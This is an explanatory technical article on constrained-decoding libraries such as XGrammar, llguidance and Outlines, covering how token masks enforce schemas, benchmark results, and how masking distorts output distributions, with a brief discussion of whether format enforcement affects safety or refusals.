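# Guided generation libraries for language models and whether they improve safety or only format compliance

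## What guided generation libraries do and what safety would mean

Guided generation makes a language model write in an exact format. A developer supplies a formal description of the permitted output, such as a list of the fields a record must have, and a software library blocks any continuation that would violate it as the model writes. The technique is also called constrained decoding, structured generation or structured output. Microsoft's Guidance library popularized it in 2023, as Moskal, Nori and colleagues recount in *LLGuidance*. It became mainstream in August 2024, when OpenAI added it to its API.

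Guided generation libraries can rule out malformed output altogether, and people may hope that they also make models safer. MLC, which develops XGrammar, one of the main libraries, recommends it in *XGrammar-2* (2026) for enforcing formats, not for changing the meaning of what a model writes. This recommendation leaves open whether enforcing a format affects meaning anyway, and in particular whether it affects a model's trained habit of declining harmful requests.

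### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Moskal and colleagues show how the tokenizer of Meta's Llama model splits a short data record, `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}`, into 12 tokens. The opening brace and first quotation mark together form one token, while "ULTIMATE" is split into three. A model's vocabulary typically contains between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens.

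The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and these probabilities add up to 1. A simple piece of code then samples a token, which means drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. The model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the loop repeats until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit.

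Any token with a probability above zero can therefore be drawn, including one that breaks the format, and the risk grows with the length of the output. If each token of a 1,000-token record had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the format, only about 37% of records would come out intact. A guided generation library intervenes after the model has computed the probabilities and before a token is drawn, without changing the model itself.

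A model generates refusals in the same loop. After pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text, a model has no particular tendency to decline anything. Developers add that tendency through refusal training, in which they show the model harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or have people or other models score its answers and reward it for declining. The training shifts probabilities, so that after a request for help with a burglary, openings like "I'm sorry" become likely and the first words of a burglary plan become unlikely. Companies often run separate filters around a model as well, but the refusal itself is a string of tokens, so anything that interferes with sampling can interfere with it. The sample refusal in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) begins with "I'm sorry", which cannot begin a JSON record. A library that allowed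 only JSON would block the first word, so OpenAI lets refusals bypass the schema and returns them in a separate field.

### Four ways to get a format

A program that reads a model's answer usually stops with an error if a bracket is missing or the answer opens with "Here is your data:", which a human reader could cope with. One of OpenAI's examples is a program that turns meeting notes into a list of tasks, each with a description, an owner and a due date. The program can file the tasks only if every record has those fields under those names. Correct formatting matters even more for a tool call, a structured output that a program executes as an action, such as a database query or a shell command.

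Developers usually describe such records in JSON, a common text format for data, and specify the required fields, types and permitted values in a schema. If a schema is too narrow, they can use a regular expression, which is a pattern for strings, or a grammar, which is a set of rules that defines which strings are permitted. Context-free grammars can describe nesting, such as brackets inside brackets, so they cover JSON and most programming languages.

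The simplest way to get a particular format is to ask for it in the prompt ("answer in JSON with the following fields"). This often works, and examples help, but the output may not follow the instruction. vLLM's introduction to structured decoding, a guest post by BentoML and Red Hat, explains that the output is still sampled from a probability distribution, so nothing guarantees that it will parse.

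A developer can also check the output after it is generated and ask again if it fails. This keeps malformed records out of the rest of the program, but it doesn't affect the text while the model is writing it, and the number of attempts a difficult schema will need is unpredictable.

Training a model on the format makes it more likely to produce output that follows it. On OpenAI's own evaluation of complex schemas, the older gpt-4-0613 scored below 40%, while gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained to understand such schemas, scored 93%. OpenAI judged that still too unreliable for developers to build on. Training is also expensive for anyone without a laboratory's resources, since it involves collecting data, running the training and evaluating the result.

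The last method is a mask, a list of the tokens forbidden at one step. Before the model samples each token, the library finds the tokens that would break the format and sets their probability to zero. With a mask added, the same OpenAI model scored 100%. The model cannot produce a masked token even if it ignores its instructions, and masking is the only one of the four methods that provides a guarantee at each token.

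Even so, the guarantee covers each step of generation, not completion of the record. An output that reaches the length limit is cut off. Willison's blog post on the launch, *OpenAI*, quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI on a worse failure, in which a model keeps printing technically valid text without ever closing the record. The user then waits for the limit and pays for the useless tokens. Sanders called such failures rarer but more catastrophic than ordinary format errors, but still recommended the strict setting in 99% of cases.

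People often combine the methods. OpenAI, for example, uses both training and masking. vLLM's *Structured Outputs* advises users of the vLLM server to describe the schema in the prompt even when a mask enforces it, because this can notably improve results in most cases. This is probably because a mask only removes tokens and adds nothing to the text the model reads, so without the description the model has to infer what a field is for.

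### The libraries and the servers that call them

The software has two layers. Outlines, llguidance and XGrammar are libraries that compute masks. The inference servers vLLM and SGLang run a model for many users at once and call one of these libraries as a backend. A commercial API hides both layers from the developer, who sends a schema and gets JSON back.

A tool may therefore run a grammar engine that goes by a different name. Guidance has used llguidance as its grammar engine since January 2025, and OpenAI has used it for JSON schemas since May 2025, according to the project history in Moskal's *llguidance-1.7.5 metadata and description*. llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, has its own grammar engine, but its *llguidance.md* describes a build option that hands JSON schemas to llguidance instead. The *XGrammar* page on PyPI, the Python package index, lists the library as the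 default in both vLLM and SGLang. SGLang's *Structured Outputs* confirms this for SGLang, but vLLM's documentation gives its default as "auto", which picks a backend to suit the request.

The tools also differ in which constraints they support. JSON Schema is a large standard, and most tools implement only part of it. llama.cpp's *GBNF Guide* warns that the converter silently skips unsupported features, so an output can satisfy the grammar and still violate the developer's schema. With Outlines, some models support only some of the constraints in its *Output Types*. The table's version number for Outlines comes from a third-party index, DepScope's *outlines*.

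The structural tags listed in the table constrain marked parts of the output, such as a tool call, and leave the rest free. The model can then reason in ordinary prose and still produce a call that parses.

| Tool | Constraints it accepts | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines (library) | Python types, multiple choice, JSON Schema, regular expressions, context-free grammars | Version 1.2.12 | Outlines; DepScope |
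| Guidance and llguidance (libraries) | A large subset of JSON Schema, regular expressions, context-free grammars | llguidance at version 1.7.5; it serves as Guidance's engine | Moskal |
| XGrammar (library) | JSON Schema, regular expressions, context-free grammars, structural tags | Version 0.2.9; XGrammar-2 came out in May 2026 | PyPI; MLC |
| llama.cpp grammars | Grammars in its own GBNF notation, a subset of JSON Schema | Built into llama.cpp; llguidance optional | llama.cpp; llama.cpp |
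| vLLM (server) | Multiple choice, regular expressions, JSON Schema, context-free grammars, structural tags | Calls XGrammar or Guidance; version 0.12.0 dropped the older "guided" parameters | vLLM |
| SGLang (server) | JSON Schema, regular expressions, grammars, structural tags | Calls XGrammar by default, Outlines or llguidance on request | SGLang |
| OpenAI's Structured Outputs (commercial API) | A subset of JSON Schema, for replies or for tool calls | Available since August 2024; runs on llguidance | OpenAI; Moskal |

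### Valid, correct and safe

Everything in the table enforces format validity, which means that the output satisfies the schema or grammar, regardless of its content. Content is correct if its statements are true or if it does what the user asked for. Behaviour is safe if the output gives no harmful help and no harmful action follows when a program executes it. A short program can check validity without knowing anything about the world, but checking correctness requires knowing the right answer, and checking safety requires judging the consequences.

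SGLang's documentation contains a harmless example of a grammar that permits wrong answers. The prompt asks for information about the capital of France. The grammar permits the name of one of four cities (London, Paris, Berlin, Rome), or a sentence of the form "*city* is the capital of *country*" with one of four countries. Two of the 20 permitted outputs answer the question, and the other 18 include "London is the capital of France". The grammar rules out many irrelevant or wrong outputs, including "Lyon", but it leaves the choice between Paris and London to the model. OpenAI warned of the same limit at launch, noting that a record can match its schema exactly and still contain a wrong step in an equation.

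Valid formatting still helps correctness when a program has to read the output, because a tool call that does not parse cannot be the right call. MLC reports such gains in tool-calling accuracy, with the largest for smaller models. The developers ran the test themselves, but the mechanism is plausible because in many cases the gain came from removing format failures.

Safety does not depend on validity in this way. A refusal in plain prose breaks the schema but may be the safest possible output. A malformed command to delete a customer database does nothing, but a mask that corrects the format makes the command work. A schema with the fields "materials" and "steps" fits a recipe for bread or poison equally well. Whether a constraint makes a system safer depends on what it excludes, and a schema written only to make output parseable is not designed to exclude harmful content.

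### What an experiment changes

People who compare "structured" with "free" output may be changing any of four things, and the word "structured" does not tell the reader which.

Guided generation libraries may change the wording of the prompt. A format instruction can change an answer's content as well as its layout, even though it doesn't forbid any tokens, because the model computes its probabilities from text that includes the instruction.

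Guided generation libraries may change which answers a model can give. An example in vLLM's documentation lets the model label a sentence "positive" or "negative", with no label for "neutral" or "cannot tell". In another example, the user asks for the username and email columns of a table called "users", but the grammar permits only queries on `col_1` and `col_2` in `table_1` or `table_2`. The model can write 16 different valid queries, and none of them fetches what the user wanted. An experimenter who scored this setup would measure zero accuracy because of the names in the grammar. An experimenter can also restrict the answers without a mask, by listing the options in the prompt.

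The same data can be returned through a tool call or an ordinary reply. Before OpenAI offered schemas for ordinary replies, Willison defined functions he never intended to execute, just to get records from the API in the right format. The model produces these records as tool calls, and models may behave differently when making tool calls. Sanders said that having two interfaces let OpenAI teach the model different default behaviours and styles for each. At launch, a function call could also include a sentence of ordinary text, while the schema-bound reply contained only JSON. Some systems also force the model to answer with a tool call, whatever the request. Any of these factors could cause a difference between chat and tool calls, even without the mask.

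Finally, to isolate the effect of the mask itself, an experimenter has to run the model with the mask on and off while keeping the prompt, the permitted answers and the channel fixed. A developer who follows vLLM's advice adds the schema to the prompt and turns on the mask at the same time, so comparing the system before and after doesn't separate their effects. If a model refuses less often when it has to pick from a list of options, that result may or may not hold for a JSON schema with a free-text field, where the model could still write a refusal. An experimenter would have to test that case separately.

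## How a library enforces a format at each token

A guided generation library first compiles the schema into a structure that can check text one character at a time. It then runs the same short loop for every token the model generates.

The library tracks the parser state, which is the text's current position in the grammar. In a JSON record, this position changes with every brace, field name and comma, and Red Hat (2025) notes that the tokens allowed after an opening brace change as the model emits each field. The library uses the parser state to find which tokens would still allow the text to be completed according to the grammar. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The sampler then draws a token, the library advances the parser state by the characters in that token, and the process repeats.

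"Completable" has an exact definition. Call the text so far x, the vocabulary V, and the set of all complete outputs that the schema permits L. The permitted tokens, as Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define them, are

`A(x) = { v ∈ V : xvy ∈ L for some string y }`

where xvy stands for the text so far, then the token v, then any further text y. A token is permitted if at least one valid output begins with the text so far plus that token. The end marker follows a simpler rule: the library permits it only when x is already a complete output.

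If p(v | x) is the model's probability for the token v, the masked probability is

`q(v | x) = p(v | x) / Z(x)` if v is in A(x), and 0 otherwise,

where Z(x) is the sum of the model's probabilities over all the permitted tokens. Libraries usually do this one stage earlier, on the raw scores (logits) that the model turns into probabilities. They set the score of a forbidden token to minus infinity, which becomes a probability of exactly zero. As Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, point out, the permitted tokens keep their relative probabilities, so a token that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. That holds at each single step, though not for whole answers.

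Moskal and colleagues explain masking by describing a slower method that produces the same distribution. The program samples a token, checks it, and if it breaks the format, excludes it and samples again. In the worst case, the program goes through the entire vocabulary while the model is idle. A mask depends only on tokens the model has already written, so the CPU can compute it while the GPU is still calculating the next probabilities.

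### A worked example

Suppose the pattern is `(yes|no)` and the vocabulary has nine tokens: "y", "es", "yes", "n", "o", "no", "not", "I" and an end marker.

| Text so far | Permitted tokens |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | "y", "yes", "n", "no" |
| y | "es" |
| n | "o" |
| yes | end marker |
| no | end marker |

The token "I" appears in no row because neither answer contains that letter. The token "not" is also excluded, even though its first two letters spell a valid answer, because the model has to take a token whole and no permitted output begins with "not". The end marker is missing from the first row because an empty answer matches neither word.

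Suppose the model's probabilities at the start are 50% for "I", 20% for "no", 10% for "yes", 8% for "not", 5% each for "y" and "n", and 1% each for "es" and "o". The permitted tokens total 40%, and dividing by 0.4 gives 50% for "no", 25% for "yes", and 12.5% each for "y" and "n". Masking has moved the 50% on "I", which might have begun "I don't know", to the two answers in the pattern. If the sampler draws "y", the only permitted next token is "es", so its probability becomes 100% however low the model's own probability for it was.

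The example would fail if the vocabulary had no "o". The formula would still permit "n" because it is a prefix of "no", but no token could complete the word. Real tokenizers avoid such dead ends because they include every byte as its own token, as Moskal and colleagues note.

### An index for regular expressions

Checking nine tokens at each step is easy, but GPT-2, the model used in the original experiments with the Outlines method, has a vocabulary of 50,257. Willard and Louf observed in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) that the Guidance library of the time went through the whole vocabulary and matched the text from its beginning at every step, so the computation required grew with the length of the output.

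They moved the work to before generation. Any regular expression can be turned into a finite automaton, a fixed set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with the characters that lead from one state to the next. The current state contains everything about the earlier text that affects what may follow. For each state, the library can therefore follow the characters of every token and record the tokens that lead to what *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a live state, one from which the text can still reach a valid end. The result is an index from states to permitted tokens, of which the yes/no table above is a small example. During generation the library only looks up the current state, and the average time this takes doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary.

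Willard and Louf use the example of a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the pattern forbids only "A". If the model writes ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so the index for the new state lists only "42" and "1". If the model writes "1", everything except "A" remains available.

The index can be slow to build. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured median compilation times of between 3.5 and 8 seconds per schema for Outlines, against about 0.05 seconds for llama.cpp and 0.01 or less for Guidance. When the inference server vLLM first used Outlines, it compiled schemas on the critical path of sampling, so one user's request with a new schema could delay every other request in the same batch.

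### Why nesting needs a stack

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count without limit. JSON allows lists to be nested to any depth, and each opening bracket needs a closing one. After `[[1` the model may write `]]`, but after `[1` the same token would close one bracket too many. If a schema fixes the depth, a regular expression can spell out every level. For arbitrary nesting, and for most programming languages, the library needs memory that can grow.

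The library keeps track of nesting with a stack. When the text enters a nested element, the library records where to return on top of the stack, and it removes that record when the element closes. An automaton with a stack is called a pushdown automaton. Because the stack can grow to any height, there are infinitely many possible stacks, and the library cannot prepare a mask for each in advance.

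The obvious fallback is to run the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Dong and colleagues measured this at 65.8 milliseconds per generated token for plain JSON. In their serving tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters needed only about 6 milliseconds to generate each token. Faster engines are designed to reduce the time spent on parsing.

### How the engines keep the cost down

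XGrammar can check most tokens without the whole stack. If a token stays within the current grammar rule, or opens a new rule inside it, the top of the stack is enough to accept or reject it, so XGrammar does this before generation starts. Only a token that runs past the end of the current rule depends on the rest of the stack. With the Llama 3.1 vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a JSON grammar, Dong and colleagues counted 1,134 such tokens. They ruled out most of these by working out which characters could follow each rule, which left 120 to check during generation. With all optimizations on, the time per token fell from 65.8 milliseconds to 0.018.

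Caching whole grammars works well when the same grammar recurs, but it is of little use when an AI agent offers the model dozens or hundreds of tools and the selection changes with each request. XGrammar-2 therefore caches pieces of grammars, so that a tool's schema compiled for one request can be reused in the next. It also postpones much of the work by computing a mask only when the text first reaches a given state. MLC reports that compilation is more than six times as fast as in earlier engines. A pushdown automaton can need a huge number of stacks when a grammar is ambiguous, so XGrammar-2 replaced it with an Earley parser, which keeps a list of all the partly matched rules that could fit the text so far.

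llguidance also uses an Earley parser but prepares very little in advance. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. Suppose the grammar calls for digits. The library tries the letter "a", fails, and can drop "ab", "an", "and" and "ant" without looking at them. It then tries "1", which passes, goes on to "10", "103" and "108", and abandons the branch "1e" along with "1e1" and "1e2". A simpler program called a lexer, which recognizes units such as numbers and quoted strings, does most of the checking. The parser proper has to step in for only 0.1% to 1% of tokens.

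The tree helps less inside a free-text string, where nearly every token is permitted and few branches can be dropped. For these cases, llguidance sorts the vocabulary in advance into groups of tokens that are valid in any string, and approves a whole group at once. Moskal and colleagues found that 1.6% of about 2 million masks permitted too many tokens for the tree to help much and were also unsuitable for the groups. These masks took 24% of the total time.

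Parser stack classification, which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, removes the remaining checks. Each token has a set of stacks on which the parser would accept it. Li and colleagues prove that a finite automaton can recognize this set, even though the grammar itself needs a stack. They build such an automaton for every token and merge them all into one. During generation, the library runs the current stack through the merged automaton once to get the finished mask.

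The preparation took around half a minute to a minute for each JSON schema, about 8 minutes for Java, and 80 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory for the database language SQL, the worst case. One provider could do this work and share the results with everyone who uses the same grammar and tokenizer. The method covers only deterministic grammars, in which the parser never has to track two possible interpretations of the text at once. Most programming languages and JSON schemas meet this requirement.

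### Measured times

| Engine | Task | Average time per mask (microseconds) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | JSON and JSON schemas | under 40 | Dong and colleagues |
| XGrammar | JSON schemas | 26,258 | Li and colleagues |
| XGrammar | Java | 309,514 | Li and colleagues |
| llguidance | JSON schemas | about 50 | Moskal and colleagues |
| llguidance | JSON schemas | 73 | Li and colleagues |
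| llguidance | Java | 1,352 | Li and colleagues |
| Parser stack classification | JSON schemas | 2.3 | Li and colleagues |
| Parser stack classification | Java | 2.4 | Li and colleagues |

(Li and colleagues' figures in the table are for the Llama 3 vocabulary.)

The two JSON figures for XGrammar differ by a factor of more than 600. Li and colleagues tested a later version, on a more varied set of schemas and with a single processor thread. Moskal and colleagues had already found that XGrammar needed less than 8 microseconds for half of its masks but tens or hundreds of milliseconds where its preparation did not suit the schema. A few masks that slow are enough to produce a very high average, so both figures may be right for what they measured. Every engine's best figure in the table comes from its own developers.

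For most users, the differences in the table matter less than they appear to. The processor computes the mask while the model is running, so the user waits longer only if the mask takes longer than the model. Moskal and colleagues put the available time at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds per token. Turning on XGrammar slowed the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds per token on JSON schemas. The extra speed of parser stack classification helps mainly with small models, large batches and complicated grammars.

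A constraint can speed up generation. Where a schema allows only one continuation, such as the name of a required field, Guidance can insert it without running the model. In tests by Geng and colleagues, this cut the time per token from 15 to 17 milliseconds without a constraint to between 6 and 10 milliseconds.

### Tokens that straddle the grammar

Grammars divide text into units such as names, numbers and brackets, but tokenizers divide it based on which strings are frequent, so their boundaries don't match. In Llama's tokenizer, a quotation mark and the colon after it form one token, so the model can end a field name and write the colon in one step.

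Willard and Louf illustrate the problem with a line of Python, `def foo(): pass`, of which the model has so far written `def f`. An ordinary parser would read `f` as the complete function name. But the model's vocabulary contains the token `oo(`, which completes the name and opens the bracket, so the library should permit it. The library should forbid the token `):` at this point because no bracket has been opened yet. It therefore has to check each token character by character, even when the token spans several grammar units.

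A token may contain only part of an accented letter or an emoji, which computers store as several bytes, so XGrammar works on bytes instead of characters. Li and colleagues used an existing lexer that assumes each character fits into one token. Nearly all of their samples passed, and the few failures came from this lexer, partly because of split characters and partly because it looks only one character ahead.

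The boundary problem also affects the model. In the yes/no example, the mask lets the model write "yes" as one token or as "y" and "es", because it checks only the resulting string. Models learn from text that the tokenizer has split in one standard way, so after an unusual split, the model has to continue from a token sequence it rarely saw in training.

### What the guarantee covers

The output is guaranteed to satisfy the schema if the compiled grammar matches the schema, the library computes the mask exactly, and the model reaches the end marker, but each of these conditions can fail.

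The length limit can still cut an output short, because the definition of A(x) ensures that some valid ending exists but not that it fits in the remaining tokens.

The limit matters because a grammar can let the model write forever. JSON allows any amount of whitespace between its elements, and so does the grammar that llguidance derives from a schema. The model can add one space after another following a comma, and the mask never forces it to stop because the text can still be completed validly at every step. This is probably one cause of the runaway outputs that OpenAI's Ted Sanders warned about. A stricter grammar could cap the whitespace, but the model could still repeat a phrase endlessly in a text field with no maximum length.

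With structural tags, a library deliberately enforces a format on only part of the output. When XGrammar-2 detects a tag, such as one that names a weather function, it enforces that function's schema until the call is complete. It enforces no schema if the model never writes the tag.

The loop also depends on the model writing from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, so tokens that are each valid alone can be invalid together. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a decimal point is allowed in either position, but a sampler that chooses each position separately may put one in both. Their method samples all the positions jointly from the sequences that the automaton accepts, which restores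 the guarantee for constraints that a finite automaton can express.

Implementations have bugs as well. The vLLM project found that lm-format-enforcer, another library it supported, failed to enforce the correct format in some tests with long inputs. Libraries can also wrongly reject valid text, which is harder to notice because the output still parses. Formatron, one of the engines that Li and colleagues tested, accepted only about 67% of their valid SQL samples, apparently because it rejected column aliases, a routine feature of the language. Li and colleagues also found that an SQL grammar from earlier research had no rule for the operator NOT. A model constrained by that grammar cannot write certain correct queries, and a user would see only a valid query that does something else.

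### JSONSchemaBench

For JSON schemas, the largest source of such errors is the translation from schema to grammar. Geng and colleagues tested this translation on 8,950 real schemas from GitHub repositories, function-calling data, the cluster management system Kubernetes, the Washington Post and other sources. They excluded the smallest and largest GitHub schemas in their full collection of 9,558 as too easy or too hard. They compared Guidance, llama.cpp, XGrammar, Outlines and the commercial services of OpenAI and Google. Guidance performed best, but several of the researchers, including Moskal and Nori, also develop it.

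For the open-source tools, the researchers used a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which received an instruction and two examples and then produced one output per schema. A standard validator checked each output. The researchers counted a schema as a failure if compilation or generation took more than 40 seconds. They report coverage, which is the share of all schemas for which the output was valid, and the compliance rate, which is the same share among only the schemas that the tool accepted. The compliance rate therefore measures how far a developer can rely on a tool once it has accepted a schema.

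| Tool | Function calls: coverage (compliance) | GitHub, 30–100 fields: coverage (compliance) | GitHub, 100–500 fields: coverage (compliance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% (90%) | 38% (38%) | 13% (13%) |
| Guidance | 96% (98%) | 69% (87%) | 41% (69%) |
| llama.cpp | 95% (97%) | 57% (74%) | 39% (63%) |
| XGrammar | 93% (93%) | 52% (66%) | 28% (41%) |
| Outlines | 95% (96%) | 29% (40%) | 3% (6%) |
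| OpenAI | 89% (100%) | 12% (92%) | 9% (100%) |

On simple function calls, the unconstrained model already got the format right nine times out of ten, and the tools added a few percentage points. The tools helped far more on large schemas, but even the best one produced a valid record for only 41% of them. Outlines did worse than no constraint on the two harder sets, mainly because it ran out of time. It took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process some common features, such as minimum and maximum list lengths.

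OpenAI's service has the lowest coverage in most of the table because it rejected most of the complex schemas, but its output almost always complied with the schemas it accepted. Its coverage is not directly comparable with that of the open-source tools because it used a different underlying model. Google's Gemini behaved similarly on function calls, with 86% coverage and full compliance, but it supported less than 1% of the schemas in most of the harder sets. A refusal to compile is inconvenient, but the developer can see it, whereas a tool that accepts a schema and enforces only part of it gives no warning.

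The difference is plainer in the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories, roughly one for each feature of the standard, with examples of valid and invalid records. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories but let through at least one invalid record in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 categories and let an invalid record through in one. Outlines and llama.cpp also failed mostly at compilation. When their schemas did compile, Outlines blocked valid records in 16 categories and admitted invalid ones in 8, while llama.cpp did so in 18 and 7.

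These results date from January 2025, and the tools have changed since. OpenAI switched to llguidance a few months later, which according to Moskal and colleagues increased the range of schema features it supports, and XGrammar has a new parser. In Li and colleagues' 2026 tests on 1,000 schemas, XGrammar handled 100% of the sample records correctly and llguidance 99.9%. The tests included only schemas for which a converter had already produced a grammar that sorted every sample record correctly, so the scores overstate the improvement. They do suggest that the engines compute masks reliably once they have the right grammar, and that most of the earlier failures came from translation or timeouts. A developer who uses an elaborate schema still has good reason to run a validator on the finished output.

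### What a mask depends on

In Moskal and colleagues' pseudo-code, the function that computes the mask takes only the parser, which contains the grammar and the text the model has written so far. The function does not take the user's request or the model's probabilities as inputs. If one user makes a harmless request and another makes a dangerous one under the same schema, the masks are identical for as long as the outputs are.

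Inside a text field, a mask hardly restricts the model. More than half of the masks that Moskal and colleagues recorded left at least 85% of the vocabulary available, which is typical inside a string. The model can therefore write false statements or harmful instructions there, as long as the quotation marks and special characters are formatted correctly.

Reported "accuracy" can mean only that the output has valid syntax. Dong and colleagues report that XGrammar raised the accuracy of function calling from 62% to 100%, but they measured whether the output had the right syntax. Li and colleagues applied a stricter test to a similar task, counting a record as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly. With a schema mask, the accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters rose from 55.6% to 68.7%. The mask enforced the full schema in all but 5 of the 99 cases, so most of the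 remaining errors were probably valid records with the wrong content.

An example in Willard and Louf's paper shows that an answer can match the required format and still be wrong. They asked GPT-2 in what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, the model gave a rambling answer about a Professor Chomsky born in about 1895 near Paris. With a pattern that permits only "19" followed by two digits, it answered 1952. The correct year is 1928, which the pattern also permits.

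## How masking changes the probability of the remaining answers

A mask preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step, but it can still change the relative probabilities of complete answers. Suppose a schema permits only two answers, one beginning with token A and the other with token B. The model starts with A with a probability of 0.6 and with B with a probability of 0.4. Without a mask, it has a 10% chance of completing the valid answer after A and a 90% chance after B.

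A developer could get valid output without a mask by letting the model write 1,000 complete outputs and discarding the invalid ones. About 600 would begin with A, of which 60 would be valid, and about 400 would begin with B, of which 360 would be valid. Of the 420 valid outputs, 14% begin with A and 86% with B. This procedure conditions the model's distribution on validity, which means restricting it to valid outputs and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.

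With a mask, by contrast, 60% of outputs begin with A, because the mask removes neither A nor B at the first step. After A, the mask blocks every continuation that would break the format, so the model has to produce the valid continuation, which it would otherwise have produced only one time in ten.

| | Valid answer beginning with A | Valid answer beginning with B | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|
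| No constraint | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| Masking | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| True conditioning | 14% | 86% | 0% |

Resampling one token at a time, as in Moskal and colleagues' explanation of masking, also gives 60% and 40%, because it keeps the tokens already chosen. If the whole output is discarded and sampled again, the model can begin with B on the next attempt.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, named the problem of sampling from the conditioned distribution and worked out what a correct method would have to compute. If P(w) is the model's probability for a complete output w, and L is again the set of valid outputs, the target is

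`Q(w) = P(w) / (sum of P over all outputs in L)` if w is in L, and 0 otherwise.

To sample from Q one token at a time, a program needs to know how likely each partial text is to end well. Park and colleagues call this the expected future grammaticality, written c(x). It is the probability that the model, continuing from the text x without a mask, produces a valid output. The correct probability for the next token v is then

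`Q(v | x) = p(v | x) · c(xv) / c(x)`

In the example, c is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, so the weights are 0.06 and 0.36, which normalize to 14% and 86%. Masking in effect replaces c with 1 for every token that has a valid continuation, however unlikely.

Masking therefore causes no distortion when all the permitted tokens have the same probability c of leading to valid output. A model that already follows the format almost every time nearly meets this condition, since its c is close to 1 everywhere. The distortion is largest where one permitted token usually leads to valid output and another usually doesn't.

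Park and colleagues showed this by asking the Mixtral 8x7B model for a binary string that ends with a 1. Without a constraint, it complied about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that permits only 00000 and the five-digit strings that begin with 1. The model was about equally likely to begin with either digit, but after a 0 the mask forced it to write 00000, which ends with the wrong digit. Only 30% of the masked outputs ended with a 1, even though half of the valid strings that begin with 1 also end with 1 and the model strongly favoured those endings.

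*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version in which the model has no preference between the digits. The grammar permits 17 strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, and the other 16 strings share the rest.

No known method efficiently computes c exactly for a large language model and a general grammar. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. Correction methods therefore either estimate c or sample repeatedly so that they don't need it.

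### Methods that correct the distortion

Rejection sampling, which discards whole outputs that break the grammar, is exact but often impractical. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for test files for the SQLite database engine, and only 2 of 500 outputs satisfied their grammar.

Park and colleagues proposed ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), which starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes along the path of each output. These records give an upper limit on c for every partial text generated so far, and ASAp uses the limits to adjust the next output. In the binary example, one output of 00000 is enough to establish that the model almost never continues validly after an initial 0, so ASAp rarely starts with 0 again.

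In tests with the Mistral 7B model on 36 problems, with 2,000 outputs for each, ASAp came closer to the target than masking on the two kinds of programming problem, but not on the six sentence-parsing problems. Its effect on correctness was mixed. On one string-manipulation problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and masking only 12 times. On another, which asks for a program that turns names into initials, ASAp succeeded 69 times and masking 363 times. ASAp was converging slowly on that problem, and masking happened to favour the most likely outcome.

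*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains why ASAp converges slowly. ASAp can avoid an error only after encountering it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the output. When many different errors are likely, ASAp becomes about as slow as rejection sampling.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start with a masked output and revise it, using a standard statistical technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). At each step, their program cuts the output at some point and has the masked model rewrite the rest. It accepts or rejects the new version based on how likely the unmasked model is to write each version and how likely the rewriting procedure is to produce each. In the example with A and B, the simplest variant, which always rewrites from the start, would accept every move from A to B but only one in nine moves back. Over many steps, the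 shares settle at 14% for A and 86% for B.

They measured the distance from the target with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. After ten steps, the divergence was 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than with masking, depending on the variant. They also tested whether the correction helped a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running software on many varied inputs. Starting from 100 of their best SQLite files, the fuzzer reached 33.7% of the software's code branches in an hour, compared with 28.3% when it started from files generated with masking.

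The gain in coverage is real but only loosely related to the distance from the target. Of the three MCMC variants, the one that covered the most code was the furthest from the target, although the differences were small. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested only one model and two pieces of software.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARS, a method that makes rejection sampling faster while keeping it exact. The model writes without an ordinary mask. After each attempt, CARS rules out every token that the grammar forbade at any point along the path, and lowers the probability of the openings that lead to those tokens. An older adaptive method rules out only the error that the model made. In the paper's example, the grammar allows sums such as "1+0+1". If the model writes "0++", the older method removes about 9% of the total probability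 from future attempts, while CARS removes about 63%. In some of the paper's fuzzing tests, CARS still rejected 70% to 95% of attempts after 100 samples, but the older method rejected more than 99% even after 1,000.

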